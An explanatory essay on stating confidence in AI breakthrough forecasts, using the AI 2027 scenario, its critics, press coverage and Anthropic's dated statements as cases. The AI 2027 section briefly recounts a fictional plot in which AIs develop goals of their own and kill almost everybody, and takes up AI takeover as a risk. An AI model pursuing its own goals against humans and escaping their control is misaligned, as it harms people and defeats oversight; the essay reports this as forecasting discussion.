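# Stating confidence in speculative forecasts of AI breakthroughs

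## What a timeline forecast claims and what a disclaimer adds

A timeline forecast is a statement about when AI will reach some milestone. The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but some forecasts cover narrower events, such as the full automation of coding. Researchers, company heads and forecasting groups publish widely differing dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, includes central estimates of 2030 from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee; 2038 from Ord; and 2045 from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. The estimates differ partly because the three are forecasting slightly different milestones.

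People who forecast the year of an AI breakthrough often add that they are very uncertain. This is a disclaimer, a statement that limits how much confidence readers should place in the forecast. What it adds depends on what the forecaster claimed by naming the year.

### The distribution behind the year

Someone who does not know when AGI will arrive still finds some dates likelier than others. A probability distribution makes this explicit by spreading 100% over all the possible arrival dates, including "never". Here is an invented one:

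| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 2% in each year | 95% by the end of 2050 |
| After 2050, or never | 5% in all | |

If this forecaster prints a single year, there are two obvious candidates. The modal year is the one with the highest probability, 2028. The median year is the one by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, and that is 2030, since the running total is 45% at the end of 2029 and 55% a year later. The modal year is the likeliest single year and still an unlikely one: the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that 2028 will end without AGI. (The ordinary average is no help here. Any probability on "never" leaves the average date undefined.)

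The median comes later than the mode because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late, so the distribution has a long tail on one side. Real forecasts have this shape too. In the distribution Ord reports for Kokotajlo, the mode is 2028, the chance of arrival by then is 27%, and the median is 2030. The mode also depends on the length of the periods being compared. When Ord groups the same distribution by US presidential term, the next term is the most likely at 35%, although the current term, at 28%, contains the most likely year.

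The 80% interval is more informative than either year. It runs from the date by which arrival has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance. In the table, that is from the end of 2027 to some point in 2048, with a 20% chance that arrival falls outside it. Kokotajlo's interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally grasps this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks "no idea" is a better summary than "4 years", though he grants that it undersells the information in the distribution. He is right, because a 30% chance by the end of 2028, as in the invented example, is a lot to ignore if the event would change the world.

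Forecasters give a single year mostly because that is how people talk. *The logic of guesses*, a study of how people communicate probabilistic information, starts from the idea that reciting a whole distribution would take too long, so speakers offer a simple guess as a compressed version. But the listener may not know how the speaker compressed it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, cites the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who note that forecasters asked for their "best prediction", with no definition of "best", may report a mean, a median, a mode or some other point of the distribution, while users sometimes presume that it is the mean. Statisticians can sometimes work out afterwards which summary a forecaster has been reporting. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (2015) describes how to estimate this from a series of forecasts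 and outcomes. The first arrival of AGI will happen at most once and so provides no such series, which means the forecaster has to say which summary the year is.

Leaving this out can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Using the same table, one person can truthfully warn that AGI might well come by 2028, and another can truthfully object that it will more likely come after 2029. Ord suspects that a substantial amount of the public argument over short and long timelines is of this kind.

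### Five things a named year can mean

So far the year has summarized someone's probabilities, but authors also name years for other reasons. Suppose the forecaster behind the table publishes a text that mentions 2028.

A forecaster might write, "If I had to pick a year, I'd say 2028." This is her best guess, and it carries no stated probability. A best guess can be sensible and still probably wrong. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, describe an applicant, Latif, who must choose between four law schools. Of earlier applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a fine guess about where Latif will go, even though there is a 62% chance that he goes elsewhere. But if the question is "Will Latif go to Yale?", the natural guess is no. Similarly, the forecaster can answer "Which year?" with 2028 and "Will it be here by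 the end of 2028?" with no, without having changed her mind. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that two plausible requirements conflict here: that a best guess be the most likely answer, and that a person's guesses on related questions fit together.

A range such as "somewhere between 2028 and 2030" can also be a guess, since those three years hold only 45% of the probability in the table. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people guess this way because they accept a lower chance of being right in order to say something specific. A reader who mistakes such a range for an 80% interval will think the author far more confident than she is.

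"I give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028" is a probability forecast. The forecaster's claim is the percentage, and the year is just the date for which she states it. She is also committed to a 70% chance that AGI arrives later or never.

The year may also be part of a scenario, a detailed account of one way events could go: "In March 2028 the company's new model takes over its programming, and by the autumn it is running the research." The exact course of a scenario is always improbable, because each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working events out in detail produces specific hypotheses,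 which he finds valuable even where a particular one is unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, points out that defence planners also prepare for plausible and consequential contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. An improbable scenario can therefore still be useful, but its low probability is a good reason not to read its year as a forecast.

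"With our central settings, the model gives mid-2028" reports a model's output. The date follows from the model's assumptions, and the person who built the model may not believe it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, separates its models' outputs from its members' all-things-considered forecasts, which are their final probabilities after adjusting for the model's possible errors and for other evidence. In the group's August 2026 update, the model gave a 70% chance of an "Automated Coder" by January 2030, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Forecaster Brendan Halstead found this too confident and put his own figure at 60%. Adjustments can go in either direction. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in January 2026 Lifland put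 the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did, but put AI at the level of top human experts about a year and a half earlier. According to the same post, a single run with every parameter at its median value can produce a date noticeably different from the median of many simulated runs.

Finally, she may run a company and write, "We intend to build AGI by 2028," which is a goal. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's OTexts textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the available information, and goals as what one would like to happen. According to the chapter, businesses often confuse the two, and too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. Her goal is compatible with any row of the table, since she could hold it sincerely while giving it a 30% chance.

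### What a disclaimer can qualify

Readers cannot tell what "this is very uncertain" refers to, just as they cannot tell what a bare year refers to. The disclaimer could refer to at least four things, and they call for different reactions.

The doubt may be about the date, as in "It could easily come ten years later." In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues call this direct uncertainty, because it is about the quantity itself. A wider distribution expresses it fully. They contrast it with indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the underlying knowledge and is usually conveyed as a list of caveats.

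A forecaster may doubt the model itself. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The chance of heads is one half, give or take a slight imbalance in the coin. But if the person who supplied the coin is a trickster, it may have two heads, and a more precise estimate around one half would not account for that. A timeline model can likewise produce a careful interval and still be wrong about how AI progress works. Lifland had this worry in 2025, when his group's model put a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder, at December 2028. He moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes he could not identify, and he now thinks the later date looks more right.

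The definition of the milestone is another candidate, and authors easily overlook it because they know what they meant. Sarma and colleagues list several definitions of AGI now in use, from systems that do most economically valuable work at human level to systems that match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Ord adds that each definition is itself imprecise, so people might have trouble saying in which year AI met it, even after it has.

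Unstated conditions mislead readers in a similar way. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted it had not made clear whether its dates were for the world as it will actually go or for a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Its supplementary materials implied the first, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed the second. A wider interval would not have revealed this discrepancy to readers. The project has now settled on the second.

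An author may also be doubting her own ability to forecast ("I'm no expert on this") or everyone's ("nobody is good at predicting these things"). The broader doubt has some basis, since, as Sarma and colleagues observe, even people who know AI systems well have no track record of predicting AGI.

### General and specific disclaimers

"30% by 2028" expresses uncertainty more precisely than "this is speculative". Van der Bles and colleagues rank nine ways of expressing direct uncertainty by how precisely they convey its size. A full probability distribution ranks first, followed by summaries such as intervals. Lower down are categories with a published meaning (the UN's climate panel defines "likely" as 66 to 100%), then loose words such as "probably". A bare admission that uncertainty exists, such as "this is speculative", ranks seventh, above only silence and outright denial. "30% by 2028"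 belongs near the top because it fixes one point of the distribution. They meant the ranking for things that people could in principle find out now, like the number of tigers in India, so applying it to future dates goes slightly beyond its intended use, but the difference in precision still holds.

Forecasters with very different views can use the same general disclaimer. If one gives AGI by 2028 a 3% chance, another 30%, and a third 60%, all three can honestly call their forecasts speculative. A reader deciding whether to change her plans learns almost nothing from that word and needs the probability to tell which of the three views a forecaster holds.

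Giving a number also lets others check the forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives an X% chance happen about X% of the time. This can only be judged over many forecasts, so no single outcome can show whether she is calibrated. If AGI does not arrive by 2028, that will not make "30% by 2028" wrong, just as rain does not refute a 30% chance of rain. There are no resolved AGI forecasts to count, and a good record on short-term questions may not transfer. Still, the disclaimer "this is speculative" cannot be checked this way on any question.

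A general disclaimer is useful when the doubt is about the model or the author's competence, because a percentage alone would make the forecast look firmer than it is. "30% by 2028, from a model I built last month and only half trust" is more honest than either the percentage or the disclaimer alone. A general disclaimer becomes a problem when it replaces a number the author could have given.

Even a good disclaimer works only if it reaches the reader. When the *AI 2027* team launched its scenario, one member asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether they really thought things would move that fast, and answered "Sort of no". Several news outlets nevertheless implied that the team was confident of 2027. When readers miss a disclaimer, the fault may lie in the wording, the format or the reading. The wording is at fault if the author wrote "speculative" where "30%" was needed.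 The format is at fault if the 30% was in a footnote under a headline with the year in it. Authors can do less about the third case, in which the number was clear and prominent but readers still came away with a date. Ord suspects that this happens a good deal. He thinks almost everyone would understand "4 years" as something like three to five, and that most people treat a named year as the moment from which they may complain that the event hasn't happened.

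## AI 2027: what the authors said and what readers took from it

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes far better than humans at every cognitive task before the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked their drafts to make them more readable. None of them had 2027 as their median year, but some readers thought they did. The authors have left an unusually full record of how that happened, including their medians at each date, their reasons for the title, and a list of newspapers' mistakes about their views.

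### The scenario and its disclaimers

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they speed up its algorithmic research by 50%. In early 2027 they have nearly automated coding, and China steals the company's best model. As Lifland recounts the plot to AXRP, the AIs then improve themselves so quickly that they go from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on despite signs that its AIs have developed goals of their own, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everybody. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, and humans narrowly keep control.

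The title *AI 2027* is unqualified, but the forewords to the online and PDF editions both qualify the forecast. In its online edition, *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project) calls the scenario a "best guess" and one of many possible futures. It describes the task as impossible, comparable to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but still gives predictive accuracy as its goal. The PDF edition (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has a different foreword, which says that "much of this is guesswork" and calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, three years after the year in the title. The PDF foreword gives no median or probability for any date.

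Just before the story reaches 2027, AI 2027 has a box explaining why its authors are much less certain about what follows. Up to the end of 2026 they were mostly extending existing trends, but from 2027 the story depends on AIs speeding up AI research, which is harder to predict. The authors describe how, over the course of 2027, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks, and they call this "roughly our median guess". They mean the pace, because they then say it could be up to five times slower or faster. A reader could easily think they mean the year, but 2027 was not the median year for any of the authors.

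Other qualifications were further from the title. In the PDF, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved explanatory boxes into appendices. They used footnotes for some caveats, including that their account of how AIs come to have goals is partly speculative. The probabilities were in a separate supplement on timelines, which opened with a graph of three probability distributions. The supplement's main model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, depending on the variant, while forecasters from an outside company, FutureSearch, got 2032 using their own settings.

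The two endings were also partly a disclaimer. Lifland told AXRP that the authors worried a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. But both endings branch from the same story in 2027, so they reflect uncertainty about whether things go well and very little about the timing.

The clearest statement about the date was on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. He gave the launch post the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and that the rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested that readers think of the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one in five chance of things going this fast or faster. No other launch text outside the supplement came as close to giving a probability. Readers who knew this would have understood the date quite well,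 but they had to read the blog post as well as the scenario to learn it.

### Why the year stayed in the title

According to the AI Futures Project, lead author Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022, and it was still 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. He gave several reasons, the main one being an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing for the scenario's own timelines supplement.

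By then a near-final draft existed, and moving everything by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. In his launch post, Alexander says the team kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "it would be annoying to change". A co-author later gave a similar account and added that the scenario was always meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, since the team thought it better for one person to have the final say than to write by committee. The co-author was happy to help because 2027 seemed plausible enough, but has since thought that it might have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' views.

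The title didn't need to include the year, and the team considered leaving it out. Kokotajlo at first remembered having argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but when he looked up the team's survey of possible names, he found he had ranked it third, behind "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". Discussion had convinced him that the title should be short and have "27" in it. He also liked the echo of "What 2026 Looks Like", his 2021 scenario, which had held up well and to which he had half promised a sequel. In hindsight, he thinks only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027". Someone else from the discussion pointed out to him that even that option came with a web address that included 2027.

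The year 2027 started as a median forecast, became a mode while the authors were finishing the draft, and went into the title partly because it was catchy. Readers could not see this from the title, which would look the same whether the authors gave 2027 a 50% or a 20% chance.

### titotal's critique of the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. titotal complained that supplements, graphs and simulation code made a vivid story look like the product of rigorous modelling, when the modelling was far too weak to deserve the trust it was getting. titotal knew that 2027 was nobody's median and did not claim that the authors had hidden this.

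The main technical objection concerns a curve. The model forecasts AI "time horizons", where a horizon of one hour means that an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a human one hour. The forecasters gave a probability of 40 to 45% to a "superexponential" trend in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With their central estimates, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1, the third about 3.6, and so on. These times form a geometric series, and its sum can never exceed

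4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. Another reader of the code tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder in the whole model was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved later, to 2035.

Lifland argued for a curve of this kind on AXRP. He said AIs should eventually be better than humans at tasks of every length, at which point their time horizon is infinite, so the trend has to bend upwards. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the trend bends or how sharply, and he regards the difficulty of setting the curve's shape as one of the approach's two biggest limitations. titotal made the same point by drawing six curves, each of which could be defended as fitting the data if some of the points were explained away. The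 curves put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

For titotal, this meant that even the wide distributions in the supplement severely understated the uncertainty. In the terms of section 1, the spread of dates covered only direct uncertainty, while titotal doubted the model that produced the spread. A casual reader who saw all those graphs would probably have doubted the model less than before.

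Kokotajlo and Lifland replied to the critique within days and conceded several points. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not represent the model's typical output. They dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, which titotal had shown to point the other way. They also paid titotal $500. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later struck this out and wrote that the resulting changes plausibly would. In July he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, which he attributes partly to corrections to the model.

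They still thought the scenario was justified. A revised version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, but it gave a 25 to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027, which they considered plenty. They also argued that publishing a flawed model is better than publishing a bare opinion, because others can find the model's flaws. titotal's critique is good evidence for this, since nobody could have written it if Kokotajlo had simply announced a number.

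Lifland conceded that the timelines supplement lacked a prominent disclaimer that its results depended on many parameters the forecasters had chosen by judgement. He had probably assumed that this was obvious about any AGI forecast. He hesitated to add a disclaimer now because people outside the "rationalist" community, the online circle in which most of this debate took place, might conclude that the forecast was useless, when he thought it was fairly informative. He acknowledged that this could be motivated reasoning. A commenter replied that omitting the disclaimer was riskier even for someone who wanted to persuade, because a well-publicised takedown would do more harm than an upfront admission.

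Lifland's hesitation shows a drawback of disclaimers that their advocates tend to overlook. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of something enormous may fear that readers will treat it as zero if they see the words "we chose these numbers by judgement". Neither side of this exchange had data on whether readers react that way.

Other defenders of the scenario objected to titotal's conclusion that people should not base life decisions on models like this. One argued that carrying on as normal is also a bet on when AI will arrive, and that the decisions people had reportedly made because of *AI 2027*, such as saving more or moving into AI safety work, were sensible hedges under almost any plausible distribution of arrival dates. A commenter who had spent over a decade working on technology forecasts added that *AI 2027* was easily among the best 1% of such reports, and that all of them should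 be used to explore possible conclusions and test assumptions. These are good reasons to make and use rough models, but they do not answer titotal's complaint about unearned authority, because an author can publish a rough model and also label it as rough. Someone who had helped with the website thought readers should treat the supplement as a check that the authors' views did not contradict reasonable assumptions, not as the source of those views. It would have helped to say something like this at the top of the supplement.

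### The argument over the title

In November 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, attacked the title itself. He wrote that he had shaken his head when he saw it, but had not complained because he did not expect it to make any difference. In his view the authors were getting attention in 2025 by posing as prophets, and would lose credibility when 2027 came. He thought this would also hurt more careful people making similar warnings. He dislikes swapping timelines in general, which he compared to swapping star signs.

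Kokotajlo replied that the team probably would have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch. The team had interviewed him early in the project, was interested in his advice, and was not set on the name. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence may have been a mistake.

Others defended the title. Some thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention, and that the attention was worth having so long as readers understood the dangers. Another commenter thought the year would hardly matter. If AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still regards it as a normal technology, few people will criticise the authors for the date, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation designed the website, argued that people who believe AGI may be very close should say so loudly, so that others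 can respond with appropriate urgency and can see that the forecasters were wrong if AGI doesn't arrive.

Habryka makes a good argument for publishing short timelines, but it applies best to authors who believe the year on the cover is more likely than not. The *AI 2027* authors believed something weaker, and anybody who expects them to "stand corrected" in 2028 over a 20 or 30% chance has misunderstood the forecast. But the title creates that expectation. One member of the team insisted during the exchange that *AI 2027* was obviously never a confident prediction, and that the website stated this clearly. The website did express uncertainty, but the foreword was not at all clear about what the year meant.

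On 22 November the authors added a note to AI 2027. "We don't know exactly when AGI will be built", they wrote, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that "our medians were somewhat longer". The AI Futures Project says the note was added to prevent misunderstandings, and doesn't mention the argument over the title. The note is short, clear and well placed, but it came more than seven months after the launch, when most of the publicity was over.

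Yudkowsky's alternative was to say "I don't know" and name no year. Another participant doubted that he had done so himself. Yudkowsky had argued strongly against forecasts centred on 2050 and hardly ever against very early ones, had made a bet about 2030, and had suggested that children might not live to see kindergarten. The participant argued that anyone following him would have inferred a median of around 2028 to 2030, and that if dangerous AI arrives only after 2037, those implied forecasts will look worse than the explicit ones he criticised. Whether or not that is fair to Yudkowsky, withholding a date does not stop readers from inferring one, and mostly makes the inferred date harder to check.

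### The press reports of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and in early January several newspapers reported that the predicted end of the world had been delayed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". *The Guardian* ran nearly the same headline. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The business magazine *Inc.* said Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027. This is wrong even as a summary of the story, in which the extinction happens in 2030 and in only one of the endings.

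The AI Futures Project responded with a post that sorts the errors into three kinds. The first was implying that the authors had been confident some milestone would arrive in 2027. They found this error in *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror*, and answered that they had emphasised their uncertainty several times in the scenario.

The second error was to compare different statistics. Several of the papers compared the old modal year, 2027, with a date from the new model with each of its parameters set to its median. The *Washington Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Since the mode of a timeline forecast is usually earlier than its median, this comparison produces an apparent delay even if the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. For example, the person in section 1 with a modal year of 2028 and a median of 2030 could be reported as having "delayed" AGI by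 two years.

The third error was to attribute one author's numbers to another. The model's website let visitors choose among settings and used Lifland's by default. These were labeled as his in the top left corner, but journalists attributed the resulting dates to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default, which is a sensible fix because it doesn't rely on people reading the label.

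The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* is the most interesting of these articles, since its reporter got a good deal right. The article correctly describes 2027 as the "most likely year" in the original scenario. It quotes Kokotajlo's remark that his timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, and mentions that he was still very uncertain. The authors did not include it among the articles that implied they had been confident. Yet it goes on to report that the group had moved superintelligence from 2027 to 2034 and, in the same sentence as the new date, that the delay was about three years. A reader who did the subtraction would get seven. The 2034 figure came from the model with Lifland's settings, so the comparison was between Kokotajlo's old mode and a model output based on somebody else's parameters. (The article also presents Kokotajlo's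 remark as an explanation of the December update, although he had made it in November.)

This journalist saw the disclaimer about uncertainty and passed it on to readers, but still got the comparison of dates wrong. The statement "We are very uncertain" could not have prevented that error. The journalist needed the old median next to the new one, for the same person and the same milestone.

The authors accept part of the blame for this. They call the comparison "wrong, but tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. To correct that they published a history of their medians for AGI. These are the most recent entries:

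| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half, if a bare "2028" means the middle of that year, as it does in the authors' own graph. Their modal years moved less, and Lifland told AXRP that both were still around 2028 or 2029. The newspapers were therefore right that the forecasts had become later, and *The Independent*'s "about three years" is close to the actual change, but the newspapers were wrong about where the forecasts had started.

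Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their medians earlier by decades before they moved them later by a few years. The AI Futures Project traces Kokotajlo's median from roughly 2070 in 2018, a figure it reconstructs from a probability he had posted on a forecasting site, to about 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 at the launch. The forecasters moved their medians earlier again in their April 2026 update, so anyone who had learned in January that the experts had postponed AGI was out of date within about three months. In August they moved them slightly earlier still. Lifland had hinted at the April change in the interview with AXRP, which was published in August but conducted before that update. He thought his real timelines might already be shorter than the official ones, and mentioned the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model and the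 growth in revenue from its coding product.

These articles are good evidence that a professional reader can misreport a forecast that has a disclaimer attached, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because the authors chose them for being wrong and did not count the articles that were right. The authors also reported that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, but no survey shows what odds those visitors thought the authors were giving to 2027. The authors mention feedback that other people also had trouble following their changes of view, but they do not say how many people gave it. Lifland told AXRP he thinks many people rightly came to believe AGI could arrive soon, but that some fixed on 2027 exactly and others were annoyed to learn it wasn't the authors' median. He believes the name contributed to this and that people focused on the date more than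 the team had expected.

No one can tell how much of the confusion the title caused. To find out, someone would have to compare how similar readers responded to the same scenario published as "What Superintelligence Looks Like." Even under that title, the story would have been full of dates, and journalists might still have picked out 2027. The group still seems willing to use years in titles, since its newer scenario is called *AI 2040*.

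### Whether choosing the mode misleads

After the January clarifications, a commenter on another forum asked why the authors had chosen 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so the commenter thought 2029 or 2030 was the natural choice, and said that picking the single most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous". The commenter added that even 2030 sounds like science fiction to the general public, and predicted that if 2027 passes without AGI, many people will decide that these forecasters are always wrong and stop listening, just when the risk may be growing.

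A co-author replied that using the mode is fine if the year falls between about the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about what they have done. The first condition is easy to meet. Alexander described the scenario as faster than 80% of the possibilities, which would put 2027 within the range. But timeline forecasts are so wide that a great many other years would also qualify. The rule gives no reason to prefer an early year, though always choosing the mode tends to produce one.

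Another commenter made a better argument for the mode, using an everyday example. Suppose you expect a project to take six months. If you write out the steps, they may add up to only four, because the other two months are for delays that you expect but can't name in advance. The list of steps is still more useful than the six-month estimate to a colleague who wants to criticise the plan. A scenario is like that list. To stretch *AI 2027* out to 2030, the authors would have had to invent particular setbacks, each unlikely, which would have made the details less plausible even though the date was more accurate.

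The original commenter was not persuaded, arguing that if delays are normal, we should expect them, and 2027 is the right date only if no improvement is delayed. This seems right to me about the date, and it is compatible with the argument about the story. In the project example, nobody minds the four-month list as long as the six-month estimate is written at the top, but people would mind if the list were called "Finished by April".

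The final defence was that forecasters have a duty to warn. The commenter had suggested that leading figures in AI should be a little conservative about dates in public. Someone replied that the opposite was just as arguable, since it is prudent to warn people about a serious risk that could arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%. The co-author had given some weight to this at the time. The duty to warn is a strong reason to tell people about 2027, because a one in five chance of losing control of the world's most powerful technology within three years would justify extensive preparation, but it is an equally strong reason to state the probability along with the year.

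The co-author's second condition was openness about the choice. Alexander met it on his blog on launch day, and the foreword has met it since November 2025. Between those dates, a reader who went only to the website would have found plenty of humility in the foreword but no explanation there of what kind of year 2027 was meant to be.

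## Dated statements by AI companies and their scientists

Readers have more reason to be wary of dates from AI companies than of dates from others, because the companies sell the technology. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 scientists from both companies joined prominent academics in a paper that discusses how much research AI might automate by mid-2028. News reports may present all three as "insiders predict", but Anthropic made a forecast, OpenAI announced a plan, and the paper's signatories described where some trends might lead.

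### What "we expect" committed Anthropic to

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it could also take much longer. He defined powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person could do at a computer, can work on its own for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is roughly what others call AGI, though the definition is a demanding one.

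Anthropic repeated the claim five months later, when it sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its web page about the submission, Anthropic was firmer: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written something much weaker. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety group, pointed out the mismatch in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

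The wordings differ a lot in what they rule out. "As early as 2026" gives only the earliest date in a range, so someone who gave 2026 a 5% chance could write it honestly. "We expect" ordinarily means that the speaker thinks the event more likely than not. Amodei has also used "most likely" and "possibly" for similar claims. If he says that AI will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, he may mean that the chance is above 50%, or only that no other pair of years is likelier, which could be true at 25%. "Possibly" commits him to hardly anything. Greenblatt, who makes AI forecasts himself, thought some of the statements sounded like more than 50% and others like perhaps 25% or more. Ordinary readers have less context than he did, and psychologists have tested in experiments how they respond to words such as "could".

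The submission also states without hedging, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration," which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt takes this to imply a probability of maybe 80% by then, but he notes that someone could believe the statement and still put the probability by early 2027 at only 25%. It is also unclear who "we" refers to, since Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic with timelines this short apart from Amodei and Jack Clark, another co-founder.

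### The numbers Amodei gave later

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote of a "decent chance" that powerful AI would come within one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would come within the next few. Near the start, he also wrote, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." He was mainly thinking of the risks he goes on to describe, but the first possible error he mentions is that AI may advance more slowly than he imagines. A "very strong chance" is a likelihood, so a reader who takes the disclaimer literally has to disregard his most informative statement about timing.

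A few weeks later Amodei gave figures in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the rest to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

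That is fairly close to a probability distribution, with a median between early 2028 and early 2029 and a 90% point in early 2036. The figures are loose (later in the same conversation the ten-year figure became "99%, 95%"), but they are much more informative than "could" or "we expect". Amodei also seems to have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027, then only a year away, below 50%, and probably well below.

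Yet Amodei did not withdraw the earlier date when Patel read it to him. He replied that he had said we would get there "in 2026, maybe 2027", that this was still his hunch, and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. The two answers are consistent if 2026 or 2027 is his best guess and his median is later. He didn't explain it that way, and a listener could come away with either date. He also misremembered his essay, in which he said only that powerful AI could come that early.

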